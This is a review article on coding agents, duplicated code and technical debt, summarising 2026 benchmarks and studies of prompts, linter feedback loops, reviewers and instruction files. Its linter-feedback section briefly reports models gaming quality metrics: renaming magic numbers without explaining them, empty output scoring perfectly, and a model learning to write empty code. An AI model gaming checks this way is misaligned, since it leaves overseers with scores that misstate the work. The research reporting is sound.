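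The best counterargument is that an agent often writes a duplicate because it failed to find the original. If it missed `invoice_total` when it wrote `refund_total`, it may well miss one of them when the tax rate changes. This is more likely with Type-4 clones because they may share no text. An agent that searches for `1.20` will find both functions in the earlier example, but not a third that calculates the tax as `amount / 5`.

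Finding every copy isn't always enough, either. Suppose an agent finds that invoices use a rate of 21% and refunds use 20%. This may be a mistake, or somebody may have deliberately kept the old rate for refunds on purchases made before the change. To know which, someone would have to remember the reason or find it recorded in the code. This is duplicated knowledge in Thomas's sense.

Duplicated code was already causing bugs when people did all the maintenance. Huang and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Juergens and colleagues, who found that developers often changed one copy and not the other, and that this caused a significant number of faults. Code that is hard for people to read may be hard for models too. Ye and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models struggled to understand such code. Those models are now old, but agents still have to read the code they change, and duplicates give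 them more to read.

We can put the disagreement in terms of the time it takes to keep a duplicate. Suppose it would take s minutes to replace two copies with one shared function, and the logic will change m times. Each change to the second copy takes u minutes. There is also a probability x that whoever makes the change misses the copy and causes a bug that takes b minutes to deal with. Keeping the duplicate is cheaper if, roughly,

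m × (u + x × b) < s

Agents bring u, the time a programmer spends updating the extra copy, close to zero. If merging the copies takes 10 minutes, the logic changes four times and each bug takes an hour, keeping the duplicate takes less time as long as the agent misses the copy less than about 4% of the time (10 / 240). But agents also make refactoring faster. If merging the copies takes only 2 minutes of a programmer's time, the agent has to miss the copy less than 1% of the time. Faster maintenance alone therefore doesn't make DRY ("don't repeat yourself") obsolete, because agents also reduce the time it takes to remove duplicates.

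The answer depends mostly on x, which none of these comparisons measured. In SWE-CI, newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and the gains were larger for models released in 2026, so x is probably falling. x would also be lower in a project with good tests, which might catch the outdated copy before it reaches a customer. Benchmarks in which agents build on existing code, such as RepoReuse and SlopCodeBench, come closer to answering the question.

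*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a larger study, published before collecting results. The researchers will take issues that developers resolved before 2021 in a collection of 450 established open-source projects, restore each project to its state before the fix, and have agents resolve the issue again. They will then compare how duplication, complexity and other signs of technical debt build up over successive releases in the human and agent versions.

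This should show whether agents accumulate such problems faster than people do, at least for the three models in the plan, GLM-5, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. It will not settle the argument over DRY, because the tools that estimate technical debt are built on the assumption that duplicated code takes more work to maintain. To test that assumption, researchers would need to have agents maintain two versions of the same project, one with the duplicates and one without, and count the bugs in each.

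## Benchmarks in which agents build on existing code

To see how agents' code develops, and not just the finished result, researchers have to watch agents extend a project step by step. Several groups did this in 2026 with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score models automatically. Most coding benchmarks ask for one change to a fresh copy of a project and run tests on the result. In these newer ones, agents build on existing code, often code they wrote a few steps earlier, and the researchers also score its structure.

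### Why tests miss duplicated code

A test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. For example, a test might check that the refund for two $10 items is $24. `refund_total` passes whether it repeats the tax calculation or calls `invoice_total`, because both give $24, so a program with ten copies of the calculation scores as well as a program with one.

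Tests can reveal duplicated code only after somebody has changed one copy and forgotten the other, and only if a test covers the forgotten copy. A benchmark that requires only a single change ends before that can happen.

### Five turns in the same library

In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (September 2026) tried to measure the duplication directly with RepoReuse, a benchmark of 75 tasks with five turns each. In every turn, the agent adds a file with about three functions to an established Python library, such as seaborn, which draws charts. The files stay in place, so by the fifth turn the library contains four files from the same agent. The agent starts each turn with no memory of the previous ones, and nobody comments on its work or shows it test results.

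GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote the tasks. For each turn, it chose some of the library's internal functions, then wrote a requirement, a reference solution that calls those functions, and tests. The requirement describes what the new code should do but doesn't name the library's functions, so that the agent can't simply search for the names. From the second turn on, the reference solution also calls functions from earlier turns. The requirement lists these earlier functions with their inputs, outputs and behaviour, and encourages the agent to use them.

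The functions that the reference solution calls are the targets. The main measure is

reuse rate = targets that the agent's new code calls / all targets

and the researchers calculate it separately for the library's functions and for the agent's own earlier ones. If the reference solution calls two functions of each kind and the agent calls one of each, both rates are 50%. They also recorded recall, the share of targets whose code the agent opened during the turn, even if it looked at only one line.

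To find duplicates, they looked for targets that the agent had reimplemented. A target counts as reimplemented if the new code does not call it but does call at least 80% of the functions that the target itself calls. The rule covers only targets that call at least three functions, leaving out those built into Python. From this they calculated, for each turn t,

duplicated-chain rate = tasks with at least one reimplementation by turn t / all tasks

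The rule would miss `refund_total`, because `invoice_total` calls only Python's built-in `sum`. It could also count a new function that uses the same helpers for a different purpose.

The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3. All four were released in 2026, but none is among the strongest models on sale in December. Each model ran in two agent programs, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, for a total of eight combinations and 3,000 turns. The table gives the averages across the eight combinations.

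| Measure | First turn | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
| Library targets whose code the agent opened | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Library targets that the agent called | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| The agent's own earlier functions that it called | 83.9% (second turn) | 69.1% |
| Tasks with reimplemented logic so far | 13.8% | 50.8% |

Ma and colleagues report that pass rates barely changed over the same turns, so a benchmark that only ran tests would have shown almost no difference.

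The last row is a running total that can only go up, which makes it look like the worst decline. If an agent had a constant 13.8% chance of reimplementing something in each turn, the share of affected tasks after five turns would be 1 − 0.862^5, or about 52%, close to the measured 50.8%. The agents therefore kept adding duplicates at about the same rate from turn to turn, and nobody removed them.

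The effect in the second row is also smaller than the first row would suggest. Agents largely stopped reading the library's code but called almost as many of its functions as before. Ma and colleagues think the agents copied the calls from their own earlier files. This saves reading, but agents won't discover functions that no earlier file uses.

Some of the missing reuse may not be a fault, because the researchers treat the reference solution's choice of functions as the right one, and a good programmer might have built the same feature with different ones. They had no human programmers do the tasks, so the normal reuse rate is unknown. The best combination, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash in OpenCode, called 75.7% of the library targets and 86.4% of its own earlier functions.

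### Why agents rewrite functions they have read

Agents may have duplicated much of the library's code because they never found the original, since agents that read more also reused more. That can't explain why they duplicated their own code. Every combination opened at least 98.9% of its own earlier targets, yet the reuse rate for these functions ranged from 67.0% to 86.4%.

In the fourth turn of one seaborn task, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote a function, `center_within_groups`, that subtracts each group's average from the values in that group. The fifth turn asked for summaries of the centred values in each category and listed `center_within_groups` among the available functions. The agent read the function's full source code, but wrote the grouping and centring again from scratch. Its 262-line file passed all ten tests. The reference solution called the existing function and took 68 lines.

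The researchers tested whether agents needed better information about their earlier work by running OpenCode with Qwen3.7-plus on all 75 tasks under three conditions. The earlier files were in the library in every condition, and only the note about them in the requirement changed.

| Note about earlier turns | Own functions reused | Tasks with reimplemented logic by the fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
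| None | 30.0% | 89.3% |
| A list of functions with their inputs, outputs and behaviour | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| The full source code of every earlier file | 29.2% | 94.7% |

Giving the agent all its earlier code worked no better than telling it nothing. Ma and colleagues conclude that agents have enough information but are not inclined to build on existing code.

The experiment doesn't quite establish that the list itself made the difference, as the paper partly acknowledges, because the list came with a sentence encouraging the agent to reuse the functions and the full source code did not. Separating the two effects would require a fourth condition that combines the source code with the encouragement. The experiment also used only Qwen3.7-plus, which reused less library code than the other three models.

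With the short list, the agent opened about half as many files per turn as with no note (13.5 against 27.7) and reused less of the library's own code (50.5% against 58.9%). It seems to have treated the list as a complete guide to what was available.

The benchmark's rule against modifying existing files may also have encouraged rewriting. `center_within_groups` returns a whole table as rows of plain values, which is awkward to build on. A programmer who could edit the file would probably have moved the centring step into a small helper and had both functions call it. The agent had to either call the inconvenient function or write its own.

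It was also risky for an agent to reuse its earlier functions. On average, the combinations passed every test in fewer than half of the turns, so many of those functions were faulty, and the agent had no test results to identify them. New code that calls a faulty function inherits the fault. Reuse is safer in a project where somebody has already checked the code.

### Extending a program from nothing

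Agents in RepoReuse build on libraries that people designed. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts from an empty folder and then has to build on its own design. The benchmark has 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and extends the program it has.

One problem is a tool for searching source code:

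1. The first checkpoint asks for exact and pattern searches in Python files.
2. The second adds JavaScript and C++.
3. The third asks for searches that match the structure of code instead of its text.
4. The fourth adds automatic fixes.
5. The fifth adds Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that hard-codes Python's rules throughout the program at the start will have a lot to rewrite at the second and fifth checkpoints. The specifications describe only inputs and outputs, and the agent never sees the tests. As in RepoReuse, each checkpoint starts a new session, and only the code carries over.

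Orlanski and colleagues define two measures. *Erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complex. Each function has a mass,

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

and

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions.

The cut-off of 10 is the limit McCabe suggested in 1976. Suppose a program has a main function with a complexity of 15 and 64 lines, and two helpers with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The main function's mass is 15 × 8 = 120, each helper's is 4 × 5 = 20, and erosion is 120/160, or 75%. The agent then adds a feature that takes 36 lines and five conditions. If it writes a new function, that function has a complexity of 6 and a mass of 6 × 6 = 36, and erosion falls to 120/196, or 61%. If it puts the same lines into the main function, that function's mass becomes 20 × 10 = 200, and erosion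 rises to 200/240, or 83%.

*Verbosity* is the share of lines that are wasteful or copied:

verbosity = lines that break a rule or belong to a clone / all lines

A line that does both counts once. The researchers wrote 137 rules for detecting wasteful code, such as variables that the program uses only once, based partly on patterns they had seen in agents' code.

The benchmark tested 15 models. The newest were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which date from the first half of 2026 and have since had successors. No model passed every test on any of the 36 problems. GPT-5.5 did best, with a correct program at 14.8% of checkpoints. This standard is harsh because each checkpoint repeats the tests from earlier ones, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. When only the tests new to each checkpoint are counted, GPT-5.5 succeeded at 28.1% of checkpoints.

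Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, the main function that Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version read the user's options with a standard Python module, while the last used its own loop, with two nearly identical branches for each of seven options and no shared helper.

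Almost all the growth in verbosity came from copying. Over the course of a problem, the amount of duplicated structure rose by 96%, while the density of wasteful lines, those that broke any of the 137 rules, rose by 0.3%. Agents copied more as there was more code to copy.

### Whether messy code slowed the agents down

The average checkpoint cost 2.2 times as much in model fees at the end of a problem as at the start. The researchers' own figures give little support to the idea that the state of the code caused the increase. If it had, that would be relevant to the dispute over whether duplication still matters when agents do the maintenance.

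Erosion at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.018), and neither did the share of cloned lines (−0.042). Erosion predicted the next checkpoint's cost only weakly (0.167), while the number of lines predicted it much better (0.502). Most of the extra cost may therefore come from having more code to read, and any program grows as features are added.

Duplication makes a program longer, which probably adds to the cost. But problems in SlopCodeBench have only three to eight checkpoints. Agents might well cope with a tangled program of this size but fail on one that has grown for years, which is closer to the projects in which developers in METR's study lost time.

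### Agents' code and 473 human repositories

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby projects to well-known frameworks.

| | Agents' programs | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |

Agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded as the code in 473 human projects. Only 18 of those projects were more verbose than the average agent program. Across up to 30 commits from each project's history, erosion rose in 53% of the human projects, compared with 77% of the agents' runs.

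This comparison favours the people in several ways. The agents were building small command-line tools in a few sessions, while the human projects had lasted long enough to be worth studying, usually with reviewers and time for refactoring. The researchers wrote the rules for wasteful code with agents' habits in mind, so the rules may miss people's bad habits. The standard prompt included an instruction to implement the specification completely, followed by "That is all you need to do", which few teams would put in their instructions. A fairer test would have people build the same 36 programs with the same prompt and deadlines.

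High verbosity isn't always a sign of neglect either. Hugging Face's `transformers`, a popular library of AI models, is one of the most verbose human projects, at 0.451. It keeps a separate implementation for each family of models, so a lot of code is repeated.

### Prompts that improved the start

The researchers then tried two other prompts on three of the OpenAI models. The "anti-slop" prompt lists things to avoid, including unnecessary defensive checks, comments that a person wouldn't write, and very large functions. The "plan-first" prompt tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution, make sure it is correct, and then refactor.

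| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
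| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% |

Both prompts led to cleaner code. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's code was less eroded than the average human project (0.21 versus 0.34) and about as verbose (0.21 versus 0.19). So the finding that agents' code is twice as eroded as human code applies to agents that weren't asked to write clean code.

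The prompts raised the cost of a checkpoint by about 12% on average, and GPT-5.5 got fewer checkpoints fully correct with them. The code started out cleaner but generally got worse at about the same rate as without the prompts. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code was better at the end than at the beginning when it was given the anti-slop prompt.

The prompts' wording may explain some of this. From the second checkpoint on, the anti-slop prompt also included the instruction "Focus only on adding in the new features/changes below", which discourages an agent from tidying its earlier code. The code still got worse with the plan-first prompt, which included an instruction to refactor at every checkpoint. But the benchmark has no checkpoint devoted only to cleanup, which a programmer might schedule after adding several features.

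### Small tests of design

Erosion and verbosity describe a whole program. To test particular design decisions, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues wrote 21 small C++ projects, each with a tempting shortcut (*Needle in the Repo*, 2026). In one, the program already has code that checks filters such as "status is open", and the agent has to let users type filters in a new short form. The better solution converts the new form into the old one and reuses the existing checks, while the shortcut is to write a second set. Ordinary tests check whether the feature works, and a separate program inspects the code for signs of the shortcut.

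The 23 set-ups tested, with models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 36.2% of the cases on average, and the best two solved 57.1%. In 13.3% of attempts, the code passed all the functional tests but failed the structural check. Set-ups solved 53.5% of the cases that needed one change and 20.6% of those that needed several.

Three cases test reuse, with a combined success rate of 31.9%. All the successes came from one case, where the intended path was clear from the existing code and 22 of the 23 set-ups succeeded. No set-up solved the other two, which include the filter case, because the agent had to refactor first or work out for itself that the new feature belonged in the old path.

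Some of the structural checks are debatable. One case asks for a function that adds two numbers, first for whole numbers and later for other numeric types. In most set-ups, the agent wrote a separate one-line version for each type and failed because the check required a single general version. Many programmers would accept four one-line functions. The agents were also limited to reading the project and could not compile or run anything, and 8.7% of attempts did not build.

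### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) tries to reproduce a reviewer's whole verdict instead of measuring one kind of fault. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote its tasks, each spending over 40 hours per task. Cognition makes the coding agent Devin, so it has a stake in how people judge such tools.

The grading method comes from the first version of the benchmark, which Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, described in June. For each task, the maintainer writes a list of criteria and marks some of them as blockers, faults that would stop them from merging the change. Depending on the criterion, the grading program checks a solution in one of these ways:

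- It runs the maintainer's tests, and the project's own build and style checks.
- It runs the tests that the agent wrote on the old code, where they should fail. A test that passes before the fix doesn't test the fix.
- It checks whether the change touches only the files and the number of lines that it needs to.
- It has an LLM judge matters such as readability and whether the code follows the project's conventions.

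A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria that it meets.

In one example from the first version, a C++ project printed warnings in many places. The task was to write one function, `LOG_WARNING`, that sends a warning to the standard error stream, and to use it everywhere. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The user sees the same text, but if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there. The maintainer had made the issue a blocker. Under Hunt and Thomas's rule, the destination of a warning is a piece of knowledge, and Opus 4.8 had left it in several places.

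The prompts are deliberately short and leave out much of what a maintainer would expect, including the reuse of existing abstractions. Version 2.0 also adds what Cognition calls thoroughness criteria. For example, the prompt may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a parallel part, and the agent should fix both. Such a test comes close to measuring x, the chance that whoever changes one copy misses the other, which is the quantity that matters most in the argument about DRY. But the overall score doesn't separate these misses from other faults.

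| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Points lower on 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The second version has larger changes and 43% more blockers, and the models' scores differ much more on it. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a new top score of 49.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2.

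Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% is a minimum for the share of its changes that maintainers would merge, not the share itself. Attempts with a blocking fault score zero and the others score at most 100%, so at least 49.1% of attempts, and probably somewhat more, had no blocking fault. That is a high rate for tasks that experts designed to be difficult, though maintainers would still send back up to about half of the attempts.

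### What changes when a programmer is watching

In all four benchmarks, the agent works without a person to correct it. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of the earlier version, says the agent works autonomously in a container, a sealed-off computing environment. The results are therefore evidence about unsupervised agents, and a programmer who follows the agent's work can improve on them in several ways.

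The simplest way to get an agent to reuse code is to tell it what already exists. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, giving the agent a short list of functions and asking it to use them more than doubled its reuse of its own code. A programmer who knows the project can do the same in one sentence, such as "use `center_within_groups` for this". A maintainer like Denicola could do that for most of jsdom, but someone who joined the project last month, or who let an agent write the previous four files without reading them, could not.

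A programmer can also send a faulty change back for correction. If Fable 5.2 succeeds in at least 49.1% of its attempts and each attempt is independent of the last, the formula for E gives at most about one correction on average. The hypothetical change in a legacy codebase breaks even at two corrections. This estimate is optimistic because some tasks are surely much harder for the model than others. The programmer also has to notice the faults, and spends only 20 minutes on the review in the hypothetical example, while FrontierCode's graders work from criteria that took maintainers days to write.

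Programmers can also refactor between features, or have the agent do it. RepoReuse forbids changes to earlier files, and SlopCodeBench goes straight to the next feature, so neither measures how much of the duplication a little regular refactoring would remove.

However, the growth of vibe coding in the SWE-chat records suggests that many people don't supervise agents closely. For them, the benchmarks are fairly realistic.

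Duplication also slows supervision. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote 262 lines for seaborn, while the reference solution has 68. At the same reading speed, the longer version takes nearly four times as long to review. Both pass the same ten tests, so a hurried reviewer has little reason to read either closely.

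## Tests of ways to reduce rework

Practitioners recommend six main ways to reduce rework: asking for clean code in the prompt, writing the project's conventions in a file that the agent reads, feeding warnings from a linter (a program that checks code against fixed rules without running it) back to the model, having a second model review the code, working in small steps, and scheduling separate refactoring passes. Researchers have run controlled tests of the first four, but support for small steps and refactoring passes comes mostly from practice and indirect evidence.

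Most tests of ways to reduce rework are recent. In *A Survey on Large Language Model Impact on Software Evolvability and Maintainability* (2026), Matias, Freire and colleagues reviewed 87 papers from 2020 to 2024 and described the proposed remedies as scattered across isolated studies. Each team used its own tasks, models and measures, so readers could not tell which remedy worked best.

### Matching the number of model calls

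Kadam, who works at the software company Cerby, tried to compare ways of improving generated code in *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026). The first half reviews 628 studies of techniques for making the code more readable, faster or more secure. About 76% of the results showed an improvement in the quality the technique targeted, but only 70 of the studies checked any other quality. These counts are approximate because Claude Opus 5.5 extracted the results, and a second person who rechecked a sample disagreed with it about the direction of an effect roughly a fifth of the time.

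Many of the studies also compared a technique that calls the model several times with a baseline that calls it once, which can make the technique look better than it is. Suppose a model writes clean code in 30% of its attempts, and a technique that uses eight calls gets clean code 80% of the time. If you call the model eight separate times instead, the chance that at least one answer is clean is 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94%. If a program can pick out the clean answer, the technique is worse than eight separate calls.

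In the second half, Kadam therefore compared each technique with a baseline called best-of-n, which works as follows:

1. The model writes n separate answers.
2. A program discards those that fail the example tests in the prompt.
3. Linters and security checkers examine the rest, and the program keeps the answer with the lowest weighted count of warnings.

A technique that uses eight calls, including any to a critic or reviewer, has to beat best-of-8. Kadam ran ten techniques at budgets of up to 16 calls on Claude Opus 5.5 and three weaker open models. The table gives the results for Opus 5.5 on maintainability tasks. The judge is an LLM that scores readability and maintainability from 1 to 5.

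| Method (four calls unless stated) | Warnings per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer (one call) | 21.4 | 7.68 | 4.30 |
| Best of four answers | 15.3 | 7.26 | 4.73 |
| Asking for quality | 20.0 | 7.53 | 4.42 |
| Planning the structure first | 18.7 | 7.32 | 4.59 |
| Model criticises its own answer | 20.5 | 7.54 | 4.31 |
| Separate reviewer | 17.8 | 7.01 | 4.47 |
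| Feeding warnings back | 7.8 | 7.75 | 4.53 |

Every method produced fewer warnings than a single answer, but only feeding warnings back produced fewer than best-of-4, and no method got a higher score from the judge. The judge was Opus 5.5 itself, but a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave similar results overall. People who rated a sample of the code without knowing which method had produced it found no clear difference between any method and best-of-4.

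Kadam then tested 66 published techniques on one of the open models, Gemma 4 31B. Only one, CodeChain, beat best-of-n on its main target by more than the margin of error. Twenty-two did clearly worse, and 43 showed no clear difference. Chance alone would produce about two such wins in 66 comparisons.

The techniques are still useful, since 51 of the 66 improved on a single answer, but a team could get most of the improvement by drawing more answers and letting a linter choose. This approach, called best-of-n, also has weaknesses. With both Gemma models, the chosen answers failed more hidden tests in one standard benchmark as the number of answers grew. On 113 tasks in real repositories, keeping the best of four complete runs did not make Opus 5.5 succeed more often than running it once (71.9% against 75.2%, within the margin of error).

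### Asking for clean code

In Kadam's test, adding an instruction to write readable, maintainable code led all four models to produce 4 to 7 more warnings per 1,000 lines with one call per prompt. Their answers were also 9% to 14% longer, while cognitive complexity and the judges' scores barely changed. The gain in the table comes from drawing four answers, and best-of-4 with the instruction still did worse than best-of-4 without it.

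However, all the prompts already included the benchmark's own requirement, for example on naming or function length. Kadam therefore tested whether adding a general request to a specific one helps, and a programmer who currently asks for nothing might gain more. In the SlopCodeBench tests, for instance, giving agents a list of specific habits to avoid made their code much less eroded and verbose, though the code usually still got worse as quickly as without the list.

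Prompt wording also mattered in the studies Kadam reviewed. In one, telling the model to act as a developer who follows good maintainability practice reduced style warnings and complexity but slightly lowered correctness. Adding worked examples to the prompt led to more correct answers but also more warnings. In another study, almost every model failed when it had to meet five quality requirements at once and still produce correct code. These results suggest that a short list of specific requests works better than a general appeal for quality.

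### Feeding warnings back

Linter warnings give the model more definite feedback than its own review of the code. In Kadam's version of this loop, the model receives up to three warnings at a time and revises its code. A revision replaces the old version only if it passes the example tests and reduces the number of warnings.

The loop removed 61% to 64% of the maintainability warnings on all four models, far more than any other method that didn't retrain the model. The judge rated the resulting code higher than a single answer on three of the models, but lower than best-of-4 on all four. The loop therefore probably improves code a little, but by much less than the fall in warnings suggests.

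The revision loop can also break code that worked. On HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, the loop's answers passed 5 to 10 percentage points fewer hidden tests than single answers for three of the models, even though every revision had to pass the example tests. On programming contests held after the models' training ended, there was no clear loss. On the repository tasks, Opus 5.5 succeeded 66.2% of the time with the loop and 75.2% without it.

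Warnings are a reasonable measure of code quality in themselves. When Kadam rated 440 pieces of code by hand, those with fewer warnings tended to get better ratings (a correlation of −0.81). But a model told to remove warnings can do so without fixing the problems they point to. For example, if a linter objects to the unexplained number in `subtotal * 1.20`, a programmer would probably define a constant called `TAX_MULTIPLIER`. A model could instead define `VALUE_1_20 = 1.20`, which removes the warning without explaining the number.

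Kadam's review has several real cases of this:

- Human reviewers rejected 55% of one system's revisions that had passed the security checker it was trying to satisfy.
- Output that was effectively empty got a perfect maintainability index.
- A model trained only to maximise a quality score learned to write empty code or nothing but comments.

The usual protection is to run tests after every revision and judge the result with a measure the loop did not use. Kadam's results show that a few example tests are not enough. The loop makes most sense for teams that refuse to merge code with linter warnings, since the author no longer has to remove them by hand.

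### A second model as reviewer

A reviewer that has not seen the first model's reasoning may find mistakes that the first model would justify. In Kadam's test, the model that wrote the code also reviewed it, in a separate conversation and with a written checklist. The test therefore measures the effect of a separate review, not of using a different model. A different model might find more mistakes because it would miss different ones.

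Reviewed code scored better than a single answer on nearly every maintainability measure. Compared with best-of-4, reviewed code was less complex on two of the four models and no more complex on the other two. The judge preferred reviewed code on one model and best-of-4 on two, and human ratings were almost identical. On the repository tasks, Opus 5.5 succeeded 76.6% of the time with a reviewer, slightly but not significantly more often than without one.

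Reviewers seem to do better when they have evidence to work with. In a security study that Kadam reviewed, groups of models combined with a code checker beat a single model by up to 47.3%, while groups that only discussed the code beat it by 8.9% to 22.3%. More reviewers don't necessarily help. In an older study of GPT-4o-family models, set-ups with several roles fell into two groups, and the heavier group produced code that was 50% to 130% more complex but didn't pass more tests.

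None of this shows whether a model can find a duplicate of a function elsewhere in a project, which would require searching the project as well as reading the change.

### Instruction files and the success rate

Many projects now keep a file of instructions for agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent software loads at the start of each session. Programmers can use it to record how to run the tests, which libraries to use and how to name things, instead of repeating this in every prompt. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 popular GitHub projects, notes that researchers disagree about whether such files help.

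The largest of the controlled tests is *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, February 2026). The researchers ran four agents, with models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 438 tasks from real Python projects. Each agent worked both without an instruction file and with a model-generated one. On the 138 tasks from projects whose developers had written an instruction file, the agents also worked with that file.

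Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on one set of tasks and 2 points on the other, while files written by developers raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, though developers' files did significantly better than generated ones. Both kinds raised the cost of running the agents, generated files by 20% to 23% and developers' files by up to 19%. The agents largely followed the files' instructions. They ran more tests, read more files and used the tools that the files named. For example, they used the package manager uv about 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Descriptions of the project's layout did not help them find the relevant code sooner.

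*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) also found no effect on success, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, but it had only 17 tasks, too few to detect even a 30-point difference reliably. Khatri's inspection of attempts that narrowly failed is more useful. The agents had generally known enough about the project but made a mistake in the design or the code that a list of conventions would not have prevented.

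A study by Lulla and colleagues found the opposite effect on cost. According to Khatri and other researchers who cite it, agents finished 28.6% sooner and used 16.6% fewer tokens when a project had an AGENTS.md file. Khatri suggests that the results differ because the studies used different agents. That can't be the whole explanation, since Gloaguen and colleagues tested both Codex and Claude Code and the cost rose for both.

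The content of the files may matter more. In one of Khatri's three projects, the file included a warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. This result comes from only five tasks, and Khatri found it after the fact, but it makes sense that instructions about what to skip save time and instructions to run more checks add time.

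### Whether agents follow the conventions

Success rates depend on hidden tests, which usually don't check whether code follows a project's conventions. Adherence to them matters more for rework than success rates do, because a reviewer has to correct code that works but ignores the conventions.

In *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues checked whether real commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex followed the instructions in their projects' files. They had an LLM write a small program to check each instruction whose effect would be visible in the code, and were able to check 2,053 instructions this way. The agents followed 54.4% of these in every relevant commit and 37.3% in none. They followed instructions on how to write the code more often than instructions on testing (63.6% against 49.2% on average).

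Those figures are rough. The typical instruction applied to only three commits, and a researcher who inspected a sample of the checking programs found that about three in ten did not test what the instruction required. Some were too strict, such as those requiring the exact file name that the instruction gave as an example, while others passed code they had no evidence about. The study also did not compare these projects with ones that lack an instruction file, so some of the compliance may come from agents copying the code around them.

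*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports a tightly controlled test of a rule that an agent would never follow by chance, to start every function with the comment `// @tracked`. Over 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents followed the rule about equally often whether the configuration file had 25 lines or 500, wherever the rule appeared in it, and whether or not a second file contradicted it, with no detectable differences. The test therefore gives little support to the common advice to keep these files short, at least for a simple rule.

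The amount of code the agent had already written did affect compliance. The odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function. At that rate, an agent that followed the rule 95% of the time in its first function would follow it about 89% of the time in its sixteenth, although the actual decline was uneven and differed between tasks.

Agents can also follow an instruction file too closely. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects whose instruction files specified one convention, such as `print`, while all the existing code used another, such as a logging library. Agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80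 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the file and to report the conflict. Agents then matched the code in 91.4% of choices, and the rewriting stopped. The sentence would give the wrong result for a team that has just adopted a new convention and wants new code to follow it before anyone has converted the old code. Reporting conflicts is useful either way, because somebody can then correct the file.

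### Small steps

Many developers split a large job into pieces and check each one before asking for the next. This is not among Kadam's ten main techniques, so the evidence is indirect. McMillan's agents followed the rule better early in a session. In Zhu and colleagues' small C++ projects, agents did far better on cases that needed one change than on those that needed several. Both results suggest that agents do better with less to do at once, but neither study compared doing the same job whole and in pieces.

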